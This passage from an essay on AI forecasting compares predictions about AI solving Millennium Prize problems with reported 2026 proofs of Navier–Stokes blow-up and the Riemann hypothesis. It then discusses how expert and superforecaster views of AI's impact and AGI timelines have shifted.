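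The two sides also trusted different people. High forecasters often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Later reports identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. One low forecaster cited Clay's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Mayland, who gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, called Hassabis's statement the biggest influence on his forecast.

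### The Navier–Stokes claim and its status

On September 8, 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), with a written proof and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof concludes that a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had set an unreleased model to work on all six open problems, using up to 10,000 AI agents for about 88 hours. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said they hadn't expected it to solve any.

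The Lean check gives mathematicians confidence that the result is correct, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but have learned very little from it. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet recognized the proof as a solution. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated September 11, said the problem had "apparently been settled" and called the institute's review process "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

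That was still the position in late November, according to the Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Clay's statement of the problem allows an outside force, so OpenAI's result addresses the prize question, but the result leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. On November 20, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a paper claiming that it can. They left out a data file that others need to check a key step, so nobody outside the team can verify the claim yet.

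On the same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the six problems. He had developed the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks and found no errors. In December, Clay had still not decided whether to award the prize for it, and its president said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)).

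How well the forecasters did depends on whether they were predicting that AI would produce a correct proof or that Clay would recognize one. AI seems to have produced a correct proof, far earlier than most of them expected. Clay will almost certainly not recognize it by 2027, because the two-year wait after publication would end in September 2028 even if the proof were published immediately. On that question, Mayland's 2% looks better than the experts' 10%. Clay may not recognize it by 2030 either, if it takes as long as it did over Perelman's proof.

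LEAP also requires that five specialists would agree that the AI's part "likely could not have been produced without the AI". They may hesitate to say that about Navier–Stokes. Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, told NPR that everyone had expected this problem to be the next to be solved, and human mathematicians were already close. The Riemann proof looks like a stronger case, since Alpöge says Claude went well beyond him in the final stages.

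The inside-view claim that current AI cannot do such mathematics has held up worst among the reasons for low forecasts. The base rate has held up better, since an 18% chance by 2030 is compatible with an early success. But two apparent solutions within three months suggest that this rate no longer applies, because it comes from years when AI could not contribute. The argument from Clay's rules has been right so far, but it isn't evidence about AI's ability.

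Forecasters on Metaculus also expected a longer wait. Their median date for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had made forecasts. The question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it may stay open for some time.

### How forecasters have moved

LEAP asked the same question about AI's impact in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the mean expected level for 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06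 for experts. The public's mean barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

The superforecasters thus closed about half of their gap with the experts. The level they most often considered likeliest rose from 7 in 2025 to 8 in 2026. On one narrower question, they had come to expect faster progress than the experts did. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected 2030.

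About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, but 11% lowered theirs by as much, so part of the change may be noise. The overall change is still in the direction one would expect if participants had underestimated AI and were correcting themselves. They gave these answers about four months before OpenAI's announcement, so they could not have been reacting to it.

### From benchmark misses to a prior for AGI

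The missed forecasts on AI tests are evidence about how well people judge AI progress, but they don't directly test Davidson's priors. The isolated person he imagines doesn't know about MATH or the olympiad and so makes no forecast that a score could prove wrong. The misses call into question the later step, in which forecasters update on actual AI systems. Superforecasters in 2022 seem to have updated too little.

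To correct for this, we could multiply the superforecasters' odds by about three, which would raise their 9.7% average to the experts' 24.6%. Superforecasters in the tournament also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The same correction would raise this to 3%, still well below the experts' 9%. But it assumes that people who underestimate test scores underestimate AGI by the same factor, which nobody has shown. Systems could keep exceeding expectations on tests while remaining poor at judgment and ordinary work.

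We also can't identify the most reliable long-range forecasters from their short-range scores. In the Persuasion Tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, which will allow a test over eight years instead of three.

Only AGI's arrival or continued absence can test the priors themselves, and so far this has provided very little evidence. At the start of 2021, a first-trial probability of 1/300 implied a 98.4% chance of no AGI by the end of 2026, and Laplace's rule implied 91.5%. If AGI has not arrived by then, the six years favor the first prior by a likelihood ratio of only 1.08. If it has still not arrived by the end of 2050, the ratio will be only about 1.35. An early arrival would be stronger evidence, since AGI by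 the end of 2036 would favor Laplace's rule by nearly five to one, but the forecast would no longer be needed once AGI had arrived.
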